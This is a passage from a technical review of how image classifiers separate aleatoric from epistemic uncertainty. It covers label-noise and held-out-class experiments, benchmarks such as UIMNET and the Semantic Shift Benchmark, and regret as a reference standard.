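Reporting total uncertainty as both the aleatoric and the epistemic estimate gives an error of 0.5. Averaged over the four datasets, the entropy decomposition does modestly better, with errors between 0.363 (Flipout) and 0.460 (MC dropout), while Gaussian logits do worse, with errors between 0.507 and 0.729. The entropy decomposition has a lower error than Gaussian logits in 15 of the 16 combinations of method and dataset.

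These rankings differ from those in the held-out-class test. With Gaussian logits, the epistemic estimate usually did better than the aleatoric one on missing image classes, but the method does badly in these experiments. On CIFAR-10 with the entropy decomposition, deep ensembles had the best epistemic AUROC for missing classes but the worst disentanglement error of the four methods (0.415). An uncertainty method chosen by one test could therefore be the wrong choice for the other.

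Correlation is also a flawed measure of leakage because it ignores the size of a change and can miss a rise followed by a fall. An epistemic estimate that rises linearly with the noise has a correlation of 1 whether it goes from 0.010 to 0.011 or increases tenfold. An estimate that takes the values 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 at five equally spaced noise levels has a correlation of zero. With the entropy decomposition, the epistemic estimate on CIFAR-10 falls when every label is random, so some of the low correlations in the table may reflect such a pattern.

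The disentanglement error also depends on a method's settings, so if each method is tested at only one setting, differences between their scores may partly reflect the settings chosen. De Jong and colleagues varied the dropout rate of a larger network, a ResNet-18, from 0.1 to 0.9 and found the lowest error at 0.6. Accuracy barely changed up to 0.5, so they suggest 0.5 as a compromise for that network.

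### ImageNet-1k and pretrained networks

The most encouraging result comes from ImageNet-1k, where the entropy decomposition of a three-network ensemble trained from scratch gives

(0.001 + 0.026 + 0.947 + 0.015)/4 ≈ 0.25.

The first two terms show that each estimate responds to its own source of uncertainty. The last shows almost no correlation between the epistemic estimate and label noise. The remaining term, 0.947, is about 96% of the sum, so almost all the error comes from the aleatoric estimate responding to the amount of data. De Jong and colleagues conclude that on ImageNet-1k the ensemble's epistemic estimate is consistent and orthogonal, but its aleatoric estimate is not orthogonal.

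They compared this with two other measures of the ensemble's disagreement: the average divergence between pairs of members and the variance of the members' predictions. Both also followed the amount of data, but their correlations with label noise were 0.687 and 0.635, and their total errors were just over 0.4.

Each of these correlations rests on four points from a single run, with label noise at 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% or training sets at 25% to 100% of the data. For four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely. A value of 0.015 is thus weak evidence that the epistemic estimate is unaffected by label noise, and a correlation at least as strong as 0.947, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in 20. De Jong and colleagues checked this shortcut on CIFAR-10, where four steps gave a total score within 0.05 of the one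 from ten steps and repeated runs varied little. These checks support the total score more than its separate terms.

De Jong and colleagues also fine-tuned an ensemble on CIFAR-10 from shared pretrained weights. Its aleatoric and epistemic estimates both rose with label noise, and both rose when training data were removed. Its disentanglement error was 0.545, slightly worse than the score for reporting total uncertainty as both estimates, and clearly worse than the error of the ensemble trained from scratch. De Jong and colleagues conclude that findings from pretrained networks do not carry over to networks trained from scratch. But the two ensembles also differed in architecture and size (three members against ten), so pretraining may not account for the whole gap.

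### Why aleatoric estimates change with the amount of data

Wimmer and colleagues ran a similar experiment, training on 1% to 100% of the data, and most of their aleatoric estimates moved in the opposite direction. The table shows results for a ten-member ensemble on CIFAR-10, with each measure scaled to a maximum of 1.

| Share of training data | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
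| 1% | 0.710 | 0.232 |
| 2% | 0.443 | 0.332 |
| 5% | 0.253 | 0.200 |
| 10% | 0.155 | 0.152 |
| 50% | 0.062 | 0.084 |
| 100% | 0.048 | 0.071 |

The aleatoric estimate fell by more than 90% as the training set grew, even though the photographs were no less ambiguous. At 1% of the data, it included most of the uncertainty caused by the lack of training data. The epistemic estimate was also lower at 1% than at 2%. This may be chance, since results at 1% varied a good deal, but the limit on mutual information could also help explain it. With an aleatoric estimate of 0.710, the epistemic estimate can't exceed 0.290.

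Training length probably explains much of the disagreement between the two groups. De Jong and colleagues increased the number of passes through the data as the training set shrank, to keep the number of weight updates constant. With 1% of CIFAR-10, a standard 100-pass run becomes 10,000 passes through 500 images. A network trained for that long on so few images can memorise them and become confident about everything, which lowers the aleatoric estimate. Wimmer and colleagues stopped training once the validation loss had not improved for five passes, so their networks would have had less opportunity to become overconfident.

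Two further results fit this explanation. De Jong and colleagues trained networks for a fixed number of passes on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points. With little data, the networks learned too simple a boundary and gave higher aleatoric estimates, which is why the researchers adopted the adjustment. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, which used early stopping, a deep ensemble's average aleatoric and epistemic estimates on CIFAR-10 were both lower with all the training data than with 10% of it.

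If so, an experimenter can make the aleatoric estimate rise or fall with the amount of data by changing when training stops. Other choices also affect the estimate. Wimmer and colleagues found that a random forest's aleatoric estimate dropped considerably when they allowed deeper trees, though its accuracy stayed fairly stable. A held-out-class test has the same problem, because a network trained until it is confident about nearly every image may be confident about the missing class too.

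### Whether label noise leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged

The paired design relies on the assumption that shuffling labels does not add epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues instead expected epistemic uncertainty to rise somewhat, because noisy data make the class boundaries more complex while the model's capacity stays fixed.

They randomly changed between 1% and 75% of the labels in an artificial dataset with four classes. The epistemic estimate rose slightly for a random forest and stayed very low for an ensemble of small networks. They also reduced the resolution of images. For handwritten digits at 5% of the original resolution, an ensemble's aleatoric estimate was 0.762 and its epistemic estimate 0.006, on the same scale as above. The limit on mutual information would have allowed up to 0.238, so it does not explain the low value. De Jong and colleagues would count a flat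 epistemic estimate under label noise as a success, whereas Wimmer and colleagues treat flat estimates in these experiments as a sign of inconsistent behaviour. (Neither view settles the resolution results, since a degraded image may be harder to learn from as well as more ambiguous.)

A simple case shows that both expectations can be right, depending on the measure. Suppose there are two classes, and a learner estimates how often one kind of photograph has the label "cat" by counting 100 labels. If 20% of the labels have been replaced by a random choice between the classes, the true frequency is 0.9 and the standard error of the estimate is 0.03. If 40% have been replaced, the frequency is 0.8 and the standard error 0.04. The spread of plausible probabilities has grown. But mutual information, by the approximation of Jain and Bates, is

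0.03² / (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.04² / (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.005.

The noise cancels out, leaving 1/(2n), where n is the number of labels. For this learner, mutual information should stay flat while the variance of the predictions rises. The two ImageNet-1k measures that responded to noise may therefore have partly reflected a real change.

Noise also makes it harder to learn which label is most common. With only five labels, a majority vote is wrong about 0.9% of the time if 20% of the labels are random, and about 16% if 60% are. These errors count as epistemic because more labels would correct them.

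Label noise makes accuracy difficult to use as the reference. With ten classes and half the labels replaced uniformly at random, the correct class still has a probability of 0.55 and each of the others 0.05. A perfect classifier would still choose the correct class and lose no accuracy on clean test labels, so any drop in accuracy on those labels would come from imperfect learning, which is epistemic. The drop measures added aleatoric uncertainty only if the test labels are as noisy as the training labels.

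At very high noise levels, the entropy decomposition must give a low epistemic estimate, however little the classifier has learned. In the example with ten classes, the correct entropy is 1.68 out of a maximum of 2.30, so mutual information cannot exceed about 0.63 if the aleatoric estimate is right. When every label is random, the limit is zero. De Jong and colleagues attribute the drop at 100% noise to the learning task becoming meaningless, but the formula alone would produce the same drop.

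Uniform label swaps also imitate human disagreement poorly. Annotators tend to agree about a sharp picture of a ship and disagree about a small, dark animal that could be a cat or a dog. Uniform noise affects both pictures equally, so an aleatoric estimate can track it by rising by the same amount for every image, without identifying any of the ambiguous ones. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that their scores describe averages over a dataset and do not guarantee that the estimates work for individual inputs. A held-out-class test compares individual inputs, and in that respect it is a stricter test than the paired design.

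### Measuring the size of the leak

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, replaced correlation with a ratio. They trained on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 10% to 50% of the labels replaced uniformly at random, then averaged both estimates over a clean test set. Their ratio is

R = (relative increase in the epistemic estimate) / (relative increase in the aleatoric estimate).

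If noise doubles the aleatoric estimate and raises the epistemic estimate by a tenth, R is 0.1. The researchers interpret an R of 0 as perfect separation, 1 as no separation, and anything above 0.3 as substantial contamination. The table gives the absolute value of R for mutual information in networks that have a probability distribution over their weights. In the last column, only the final part of the network has this distribution, and the pretrained layers below it are frozen.

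| Labels replaced | Fashion-MNIST, whole network trained | CIFAR-10, whole network trained | CIFAR-10, frozen pretrained layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.023 | 0.040 | 1.830 |
| 20% | 0.010 | 0.012 | 1.344 |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.991 |
| 40% | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.832 |
| 50% | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.737 |

Toure and Stephens conclude that the training regime matters at least as much as the formula, which agrees with what de Jong and colleagues found for pretrained networks. But R depends heavily on the aleatoric estimate before noise is added. If noise doubles the epistemic estimate and raises the aleatoric estimate from 0.05 to 0.50, an increase of nine times the starting value, R is only 0.11. If the aleatoric estimate instead rises from 0.5 to 1.0, R is 1. A network that is very confident on clean data can therefore get a low R even when noise greatly increases its epistemic estimate.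 Some of the contrast in the table could come from different starting values, and reporting the two increases separately would show how much.

The study's main purpose was to divide mutual information among the classes. If class k has average probability μ_k and variance σ_k² across the predictions, its share is

C_k = σ_k² / (2μ_k).

The formula comes from approximating the entropy by a quadratic around the average prediction. The quadratic has no terms that mix two classes, so the total splits into one share per class. With two classes, the shares add up to Jain and Bates's approximation. Suppose one member predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for cat, dog and frog, and another predicts (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Both give cat the same probability, so its share is 0. Dog and frog each have an average of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01, so each has a share of 0.025. The sum is 0.050, close to the exact mutual information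 of 0.052.

Dividing by μ_k keeps rare classes from contributing almost nothing. The variance of a class with an average probability of 0.01 can't exceed 0.0099, however strongly the members disagree about it. But dividing by μ_k also makes the approximation unreliable for rare classes when the predictions are skewed.

Under label noise, the sum of the shares leaked less than mutual information in nine of the ten conditions with fully trained networks, but the differences were at most 0.018. It leaked slightly more in all five conditions with frozen layers. The sum was slightly better at detecting foreign inputs. With Fashion-MNIST as the known data and handwritten Japanese characters as the foreign data, its AUROC was 0.735, against 0.724 for mutual information. The shares of individual classes all did worse than the sum, ranging from 0.537 for ankle boots to 0.683 for bags. In a held-out-class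 test, the shares could show which known classes the ensemble members disagree about when given an input from an unseen class.

### The dispute over correlation

The paired design compares averages across training conditions, while an older check compares a single classifier's aleatoric and epistemic estimates across images. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* reports that, on ImageNet, the two estimates from the entropy decomposition had rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods that produce several predictions. On CIFAR-10, eleven of the twelve had correlations of at least 0.93. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh concluded that the estimates capture the same thing and that the decomposition had failed.

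De Jong and colleagues reply that good estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty will also correlate if ambiguous images are hard to learn. An estimator that gives the total uncertainty for both would produce a high correlation too, so the correlation cannot show whether an estimator separates the two.

The reply is correct, but it does not refute the original argument, because Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh had already allowed for some unavoidable correlation. ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so a classifier should have higher epistemic uncertainty on the ambiguous ones. To measure this effect, they replaced the aleatoric estimate with the disagreement among human annotators and correlated that with the models' epistemic estimates, using a related decomposition. The correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, far below the correlations between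 the aleatoric and epistemic estimates.

In their proof, de Jong and colleagues model each good estimate as a multiple of the true uncertainty plus an error. If the two errors are independent, they can only weaken the correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 between the estimates requires one of at least 0.9 between the true uncertainties. Otherwise, the errors must be related or each estimate must include some uncertainty from the other source. Both are plausible, since the decomposition calculates the two estimates from the same predictions.

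However, the 0.45 figure comes from comparing a limited number of human votes with an imperfect epistemic estimate, and errors in either would lower it. The correlation between the true uncertainties could be well above 0.45, but nobody has shown by how much.

Toure and Stephens suggest that the high correlations reflect pretraining as much as the formula. Pretraining may partly explain the correlations on ImageNet, where the benchmark used pretrained networks. But it does not explain those on CIFAR-10, which were mostly higher even though the networks were trained from scratch.

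Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's uncertainty and a distance score tuned to detect corrupted images. This shows that two useful scores can be only weakly correlated on ImageNet. But a low correlation does not by itself show that a score is useful, because a random number would also be uncorrelated with the aleatoric estimate. The distance score no longer outperformed the other methods when the corruption was more severe than in its tuning data.

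Their cross-check is stronger evidence of a failure than the correlations are. On ImageNet, the aleatoric estimates were almost always better than the epistemic ones at detecting corrupted images, and the epistemic estimates did notably well at predicting which images people disagreed about. But corruption can make an image more ambiguous, which would justify a higher aleatoric estimate.

### Noisy labels and unseen inputs together

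Classifiers used in practice are often trained on some wrong labels and also receive unfamiliar inputs. In *A Noisy Elephant in the Room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested 20 OOD detection methods on classifiers trained with unreliable labels, varying the dataset, the type and amount of noise, and the network architecture. The detectors did not separate OOD inputs well from in-distribution inputs that the classifier had misclassified. Noisy labels tend to increase the number of misclassifications, so a detector that performs well when the classifier is trained on clean labels may do much worse in practice.

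The entropy formula suggests one reason. Suppose an experimenter holds out cats and replaces half the labels of the other nine CIFAR-10 classes at random. Before the noise, the correct prediction for a clear known image could have an entropy near zero. After it, the correct prediction for a known image has an entropy of about 1.61, and the maximum total uncertainty for any image is 2.20. This leaves much less room between known and unseen images, so small errors in the estimates can give a known image a higher uncertainty than an unseen one.

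In a two-dimensional example from De Jong and colleagues, two classes are well separated on the left of the plane and overlap on the right. A network with dropout reported high epistemic uncertainty beyond the left edge of the data but not beyond the right edge, although it had no data in either place. An unseen class beyond the right edge would therefore look ambiguous rather than unfamiliar. This suggests that the AUROC of a held-out class may depend on how noisy the labels of its nearest known classes are.

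An experimenter could make this test stricter by holding out cats and shuffling labels only between ships and trucks. The ensemble would then be tested on classes with clean labels, classes with shuffled labels, and a class it had never seen. A good epistemic score should be higher for cats than for ships and trucks, even though total uncertainty may well be higher for ships and trucks. An estimator that reported total uncertainty as both its epistemic and aleatoric scores might therefore fail.

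## Image benchmarks with many held-out classes

Holding out each CIFAR-10 class in turn tests a classifier on only ten kinds of unfamiliar object. ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes, including more than a hundred dog breeds, so researchers can hold out hundreds at once and choose how closely the held-out classes resemble the known ones.

### From unrelated datasets to held-out classes

In the late 2010s, researchers usually took their unseen inputs from an unrelated dataset. For example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 would have to flag random noise, house numbers or photographs of scenes. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, objected that low-level image statistics are enough to tell such inputs from photographs of objects, and reported that trivial baselines did reasonably well on the existing benchmarks. Some of the supposedly unrelated datasets also shared classes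 with the training data. Researchers often paired CIFAR-10 with Tiny ImageNet, which also contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds.

Ahmed and Courville argue that a shift matters only if it concerns the kind of meaning the classifier is meant to identify. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a scene classifier, but an object classifier should still recognise the bed. Neither classifier should treat a new camera or a different image format as an anomaly.

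They also consider a liger, the offspring of a lion and a tiger. In their view, a classifier trained only on lions and tigers should give each class a probability of one half. If every member of an ensemble did so, the mutual information, which is the usual epistemic score, would be zero even though the animal is unfamiliar.

Their default benchmark was a leave-one-class-out test on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, which also has ten object classes. They added five groups of closely related ImageNet classes because a naturalist or a microbiologist is more likely to meet a new species than an entirely new kind of object. Their simplest uncertainty score is high when the largest class probability is low. They evaluated it by average precision, which is the precision of the alarms averaged over thresholds as the detector finds more of the unseen images. Random scoring gives an average precision equal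 to the share of unseen images in the test set, shown here as chance.

| Data | Classes | Chance | Average precision | Accuracy on known classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.0% | 34.9% | 96.0% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 10.0% | 21.1% | 85.8% |
| Hounds | 12 | 8.3% | 23.9% | 85.1% |
| Cars | 10 | 10.0% | 21.5% | 77.2% |
| Snakes | 9 | 11.1% | 18.6% | 69.7% |
| Spiders | 6 | 16.7% | 21.2% | 68.4% |
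| Fungi | 6 | 16.7% | 42.6% | 88.2% |

An unseen spider hardly stood out from the known ones, but an unseen fungus often did. Results on CIFAR-10 varied just as widely, from 14.1% for automobiles to 49.1% for deer. Liznerski and colleagues found nearly the reverse order, with deer the hardest class for most of their detectors. The two studies used different measures, but a more likely cause is that Ahmed and Courville trained their networks with class labels. A network trained this way without automobiles has still learned the truck class and can classify a car as a truck with high confidence.

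### UIMNET

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, scaled the idea up with a test suite called UIMNET. They divided ImageNet-1k as follows:

1. Pass every image through a trained network and average the features within each class.
2. Merge the two most similar classes or groups of classes, and repeat until only two groups remain.
3. Take 266 classes from one group as the known classes and 266 from the other as the held-out ones.

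The experiment used 266 known and 266 unseen ImageNet classes and left out the other 468. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, which gives 13,300 test images for each group.

They compared eight training algorithms, one of which was ordinary training. Three others changed the targets or the output layer. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, soft labels replace the targets 0 and 1 with less extreme values, and a radial basis function pushes the prediction towards an even split when the logits are extreme. Random network distillation and orthogonal certificates each train a small extra network on the known classes' features and treat its errors as a sign of unfamiliarity. The last two were Monte Carlo dropout and MIMO (multiple input, multiple output), which trains one network to classify several images at once. At test time, MIMO receives copies of the same image and averages its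 predictions, which imitates an ensemble with a fraction of the computation.

Six uncertainty measures could be used with any of the algorithms: the entropy of the prediction, the largest probability, the gap between the two largest probabilities, the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the pixels, a density score on the features, and the largest probability averaged over altered copies of the image. Some algorithms also had their own measure, such as mutual information for ensembles and dropout. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz trained each algorithm 60 times, with two sizes of network and several settings. They chose the settings by performance on known classes alone, so no information about the held-out classes could leak in through tuning.

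The table shows results for the larger network, a ResNet-50. The last column gives the share of unseen images above a threshold that flags about 5% of known images.

| Classifier and score | AUROC | Unseen images flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One ordinary network, entropy | 0.869 | 38.2% |
| Five ordinary networks, entropy | 0.874 | 37.5% |
| One MIMO network, entropy | 0.871 | 40.3% |
| Five ordinary networks, largest probability | 0.856 | 34.2% |
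| Five ordinary networks, mutual information | 0.792 | 14.4% |

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz conclude that ensembles of ordinary networks and single MIMO networks are the best choices, but their lead is very small. Random network distillation and orthogonal certificates only add extra networks to ordinary training, so all three methods should have the same AUROC for entropy. Single networks trained with these methods scored 0.859, 0.860 and 0.869. Methods that should score the same can therefore differ by 0.01, while the first three rows of the table span only 0.005.

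The last row matters more for interpreting held-out-class tests. An ensemble's mutual information detected the held-out classes much less well than the entropy of its average prediction, which measures total uncertainty. It also did worse than the entropy of a single network, which is usually taken to reflect no epistemic uncertainty. By contrast, De Jong and colleagues found the aleatoric and epistemic estimates about equally good on CIFAR-10 with small networks.

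The limit on mutual information probably does not explain this result. With 266 known classes, total uncertainty can reach ln 266 ≈ 5.58, which leaves room for both kinds of uncertainty unless the members' predictions are spread almost evenly across the classes. How Belghazi and Lopez-Paz built their ensembles may have contributed. The five members differed in learning rate, momentum, weight decay and random seed, so they may have disagreed about many known images because some of them had learned those classes less well. Repeating the test with members that differ only in random seed would show how much of the gap remains.

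Other scores did even worse. The extra networks in random network distillation and orthogonal certificates performed at about chance. For ensembles of either kind, sensitivity to the pixels had an AUROC of about 0.16, so the predictions were usually less sensitive on unseen images than on known ones. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz could not get competitive results from the density score of Mukhoti and colleagues, and suspect that density estimation is much harder with 266 classes than with ten. Spectral normalisation, which is meant to keep distances between features meaningful, slightly lowered the AUROC of a single network, from 0.869 to 0.858.

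### Whether a more accurate classifier is enough

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) introduced the Semantic Shift Benchmark in *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?* A closed-set classifier is judged only on known classes. If the hypothesis in the title holds, improving accuracy on known classes is enough to improve detection of unseen ones.

In UIMNET, detection of held-out classes improved along with accuracy on the known classes. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 71.8% to 76.2% and the AUROC of the largest probability from 0.795 to 0.846. Among the five ImageNet groups of Ahmed and Courville, detection was furthest above chance for hounds and fungi, where accuracy was highest, and closest to chance for spiders, where accuracy was lowest. A network that confuses known spiders with one another is uncertain about many of them, so its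 uncertainty does little to distinguish an unseen spider.

Accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, though. On CIFAR-10, the network trained without automobiles and the one trained without deer were about equally accurate (95.8% and 95.9%), yet their average precision was 14.1% and 49.1%. Ahmed and Courville also compared two ways of improving the same classifier. In the first, they also trained the network to predict how far an image had been rotated, which requires some information about an object's overall shape. Accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.8% and average precision from 34.9% to 40.2%. In the second, they hid a random square near the centre of each training image. Accuracy rose to 96.3%, but average precision did not improve (34.4%). They describe this as a decline, although half a point is within the variation between runs.

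### Which differences a classifier can detect

The held-out classes in UIMNET are all animals, including more than 100 dog breeds, while the known classes are mostly objects and scenes. Grouping the classes by similarity put the known and held-out sets as far apart as possible. Holding out some dog breeds and keeping others would be a very different test on the same photographs.

Long, Zhang and colleagues, in the 2026 version of *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, offer a theory of what makes such a test hard. In its simplest form, each class forms a round cloud of points with its centre at μ₁, …, μ_k. The semantic difference space is the set of directions in which the centres differ:

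S = span(μ₁ − μ₂, …, μ_(k−1) − μ_k).

Under certain assumptions about training, a linear classifier ends up with zero weight on every direction outside S. If an unseen class differs from a known class only in those directions, the classifier gives both the same outputs, so no score computed from the outputs can separate them. In the earlier example with features x₁ and x₂, once weight decay has removed the weight on x₂, an unseen class at (2, 5) gets the same prediction as a known class at (2, 0).

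The centres of k classes differ in at most k − 1 directions, so S has at most eight directions with nine known classes and at most 265 with 266. Long and colleagues extend the argument to non-linear models, but only under strong conditions, such as inputs that are independent of one another. They describe the result as a conceptual extension rather than a full account of deep networks.

To test the idea, they trained ResNet-50 classifiers on 100 dog breeds from ImageNet-1k, either as 100 separate classes or as a single "dog" class alongside 99 non-dog classes. They then tested both kinds of classifier on images of 26 held-out breeds mixed with images of the 100 training breeds. In a second test, the held-out images came from 20 non-dog classes instead. The table gives AUROCs for four of the 15 methods. Energy is a score computed from all the logits, GradNorm uses the size of the network's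 gradients, and the nearest-neighbour score is the distance to similar training images in feature space.

| Score | New breeds, one "dog" class | New breeds, 100 breed classes | Other things, one "dog" class | Other things, 100 breed classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest probability | 0.514 | 0.740 | 0.811 | 0.952 |
| Energy | 0.522 | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.978 |
| GradNorm | 0.501 | 0.589 | 0.615 | 0.943 |
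| Nearest neighbours | 0.503 | 0.754 | 0.747 | 0.980 |

With a classifier trained to recognize dogs but not breeds, all 15 methods were close to chance on new breeds. Training it to tell breeds apart raised most methods above 0.70. Similarity to the training classes also made a large difference, with the same breed classifier reaching 0.740 on new breeds and 0.952 on things that were not dogs.

The first classifier labels an unseen breed "dog", which is correct, so its confidence is justified and the near-chance results do not show that it missed a gap in its knowledge. Long and colleagues say that a new breed should not count as an unseen class when the known classes are as coarse as those of CIFAR-10. The same reasoning applies to another of their experiments, on DomainNet, a collection that includes photographs, paintings, clip art and quick sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained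 a network to recognise the style of a picture, and the style labels still apply when the object is unfamiliar. The largest probability had an AUROC of only 0.514 on unseen objects.

An unseen class is more troubling when it has no correct label but differs from a known class only in ways the network learned to ignore during training. Long and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial four-dimensional data. Three scores had AUROCs between 0.495 and 0.516 when the unseen class differed only outside S, and between 0.732 and 0.795 when it also differed inside S. It is still unknown how often real held-out classes behave like those that differed only outside S.

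### Near and far test sets

Recent benchmarks usually train classifiers on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k and take the unseen images from other datasets. In *probly*, Hofman and colleagues use two "near" sets, SSB-hard (the harder part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark) and NINCO (from *In or Out?*), and two "far" sets, iNaturalist (nature photographs) and Textures (surface patterns).

None of the four datasets has held-out classes in the strict sense, because nobody removed a class from the classifier's training data. SSB-hard comes closest because its classes belong to ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1k comes. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K may therefore have seen them. The other three datasets are separate collections.

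Long and colleagues applied ten scores to one public ImageNet-1k network. The table gives some of the resulting AUROCs on these sets. SCALE rescales the network's internal activations before computing a score. The last row is for a linear classifier trained on the network's features with true labels for half of the foreign images.

| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
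| Largest probability | 0.721 | 0.802 | 0.883 | 0.825 |
| GradNorm | 0.728 | 0.736 | 0.939 | 0.923 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.638 | 0.800 | 0.838 | 0.960 |
| SCALE | 0.772 | 0.852 | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Average of all ten | 0.711 | 0.797 | 0.913 | 0.912 |
| Classifier with labels | 0.968 | 0.936 | 0.998 | 0.993 |

Long and colleagues conclude that the choice of test set matters more than the choice of method. The averages in the table differ by about 0.20 between the easiest and hardest sets, but the method also matters, since the best and worst methods on any one set differ by 0.12 to 0.15. The ranking of methods also changes with the set. Nearest neighbours came last of the ten on SSB-hard and third on Textures, while GradNorm came last on NINCO and third on iNaturalist.

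The gap between the last row and the others is widest on SSB-hard. The network's features contain enough information to separate nearly all of these images from the known ones, so feature collapse cannot be the main reason the scores do poorly. However, the comparison favours the labelled classifier, because it trains on half of the SSB-hard images and could learn to recognise those particular classes, which no detector can do for a class that nobody has labelled.

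These ten scores do not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues compute an epistemic estimate for each method they test, using ResNet-50 networks and three runs. On the far sets, deep ensembles and CreRL clearly outperformed a single network. CreRL represents uncertainty by a credal set, a set of probability distributions that are all considered possible. The two evidential methods, EDL and PostNet, did badly both on the far sets and at abstaining on images that the classifier would get wrong. A single network was highly competitive at abstaining. Detecting errors on familiar classes and detecting images from unfamiliar ones may therefore require different methods.

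Ensembles do well on iNaturalist and Textures, but their mutual information is weak in UIMNET. These results are compatible because the unseen images differ and the ensembles are built differently. Hofman and colleagues average the results on the two far sets. The nearest-neighbour score behaves quite differently on these sets, so an average can hide that a method works on only one of them.

### Uncertainty from incomplete images

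An image can also cause uncertainty because part of the object is hidden. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, separate this from the other sources. They imagine a complete version z of the input x, such as the original of a partly masked photograph, and divide total uncertainty into three terms:

- residual aleatoric uncertainty, the average entropy that would remain if one saw z;
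- specification uncertainty, the expected reduction in entropy from seeing z;
- epistemic uncertainty, which is mutual information as before.

Suppose a mask hides half an animal, and the complete photograph is equally likely to lead to the prediction (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9) for cat and dog. The prediction for the masked photograph is then (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693. Residual aleatoric uncertainty makes up 0.325 of this, and specification uncertainty makes up the other 0.368. Under the usual decomposition, the whole 0.693 would count as aleatoric, although a photograph from another angle would remove more than half of it.

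Vashurin and colleagues report that, across several kinds of data, specification uncertainty was the best of the three at detecting incomplete inputs, and residual aleatoric uncertainty was the best at detecting errors on familiar data. For example, on a set of questions, some with deliberate omissions, one language model's specification uncertainty detected the incomplete questions with an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.521 for its epistemic uncertainty.

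The method has a limitation for held-out classes because its definitions assume that completing the input leaves the list of possible labels unchanged. If the list contains nine animals, even a complete photograph of a tenth has no correct label. A program that learned from the nine to fill in hidden parts might also complete the picture as one of them. Specification uncertainty could then be high for an unseen class even though a better photograph would not help.

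### What a large split adds to a rotation

A large split tests far more kinds of object than a rotation through ten classes, and it includes the fine distinctions that a naturalist or a doctor has to make. It also takes much less computation than removing the classes of ImageNet-1k one at a time. Five networks trained on a single split can give a separate AUROC for each of 266 held-out classes, although each AUROC would be based on only 50 unseen images. Publishing those values would show how much the result depends on the class, which cannot be seen from one overall AUROC.

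However, UIMNET's single split tests something different from a rotation. In a rotation, a classifier trained without cats is still trained on dogs. UIMNET holds out every dog breed in the split at the same time, so an unseen terrier has no close relative among the training classes. Several random splits would leave related classes on both sides and show how much the AUROC depends on which classes are held out. Ahmed and Courville advise against relying on one predefined split for the same reason.

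Known and held-out ImageNet classes come from the same collection effort, with similar sources and the same rule of one label per picture, so a detector cannot succeed merely by picking up differences in how the photographs were collected. Such differences can be detectable even when the classes are the same. ImageNet-V2 consists of new photographs of the same 1,000 classes, and Long and colleagues' labelled classifier separated them from the originals with an AUROC of 0.665. Harder photographs might explain part of that separation.

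A split within ImageNet does not test a classifier on unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar conditions. It also keeps ImageNet's labelling rule, so held-out objects may still appear in the background of the training photographs.

DomainNet lets an experimenter vary the objects and the image styles separately. When Long and colleagues trained a network to recognise 300 kinds of object in five styles, its largest class probability had an AUROC of 0.751 on new objects in familiar styles. On familiar objects in an unfamiliar style, quick line sketches, the AUROC was 0.804, so this change of style raised uncertainty more reliably than a missing class did. The higher uncertainty was justified, because the network recognised only 14.5% of the sketches. When the unfamiliar style was clip art, the network recognised 61.7% of the pictures and the AUROC was 0.530.

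## Comparisons with measured or simulated reducible error

High uncertainty is most useful where better knowledge would improve the classifier's answer. Regret measures this possible improvement as the classifier's expected error on an input minus the lowest expected error that any predictor could achieve. The AUROC for unseen inputs does not measure it, because it only compares unseen images with known ones and ignores which known images the classifier gets wrong.

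Suppose 70% of annotators label a photograph "cat" and 30% label it "dog". A classifier that predicts "dog" has an expected error of 0.7. The best prediction, "cat", has an expected error of 0.3, so the regret from predicting "dog" is 0.4. Better training could remove the 0.4, but the other 0.3 comes from the ambiguity of the photograph. A classifier that predicts "cat" has zero regret, although its prediction still differs from the labels of 30% of annotators.

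The size of the regret depends on how one scores errors. If p is the vector of true label probabilities and q the classifier's prediction, the regret is:

- under 0/1 loss, which counts wrong answers: the true probability of the best label minus that of the chosen label;
- under the Brier loss, which uses squared errors: the sum of (q_k − p_k)² over the classes;
- under log loss: the sum of p_k ln(p_k / q_k), which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p.

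Paplhám and colleagues describe an image that is a cat with probability 0.9, for which the classifier predicts 0.55. The 0/1 regret is zero because "cat" is still the predicted class, but the Brier regret is 0.245 and the log-loss regret is 0.29. For a learner that averages exactly over all plausible weight settings, mutual information equals the log-loss regret averaged over those settings, so regret is a fair standard for judging mutual information.

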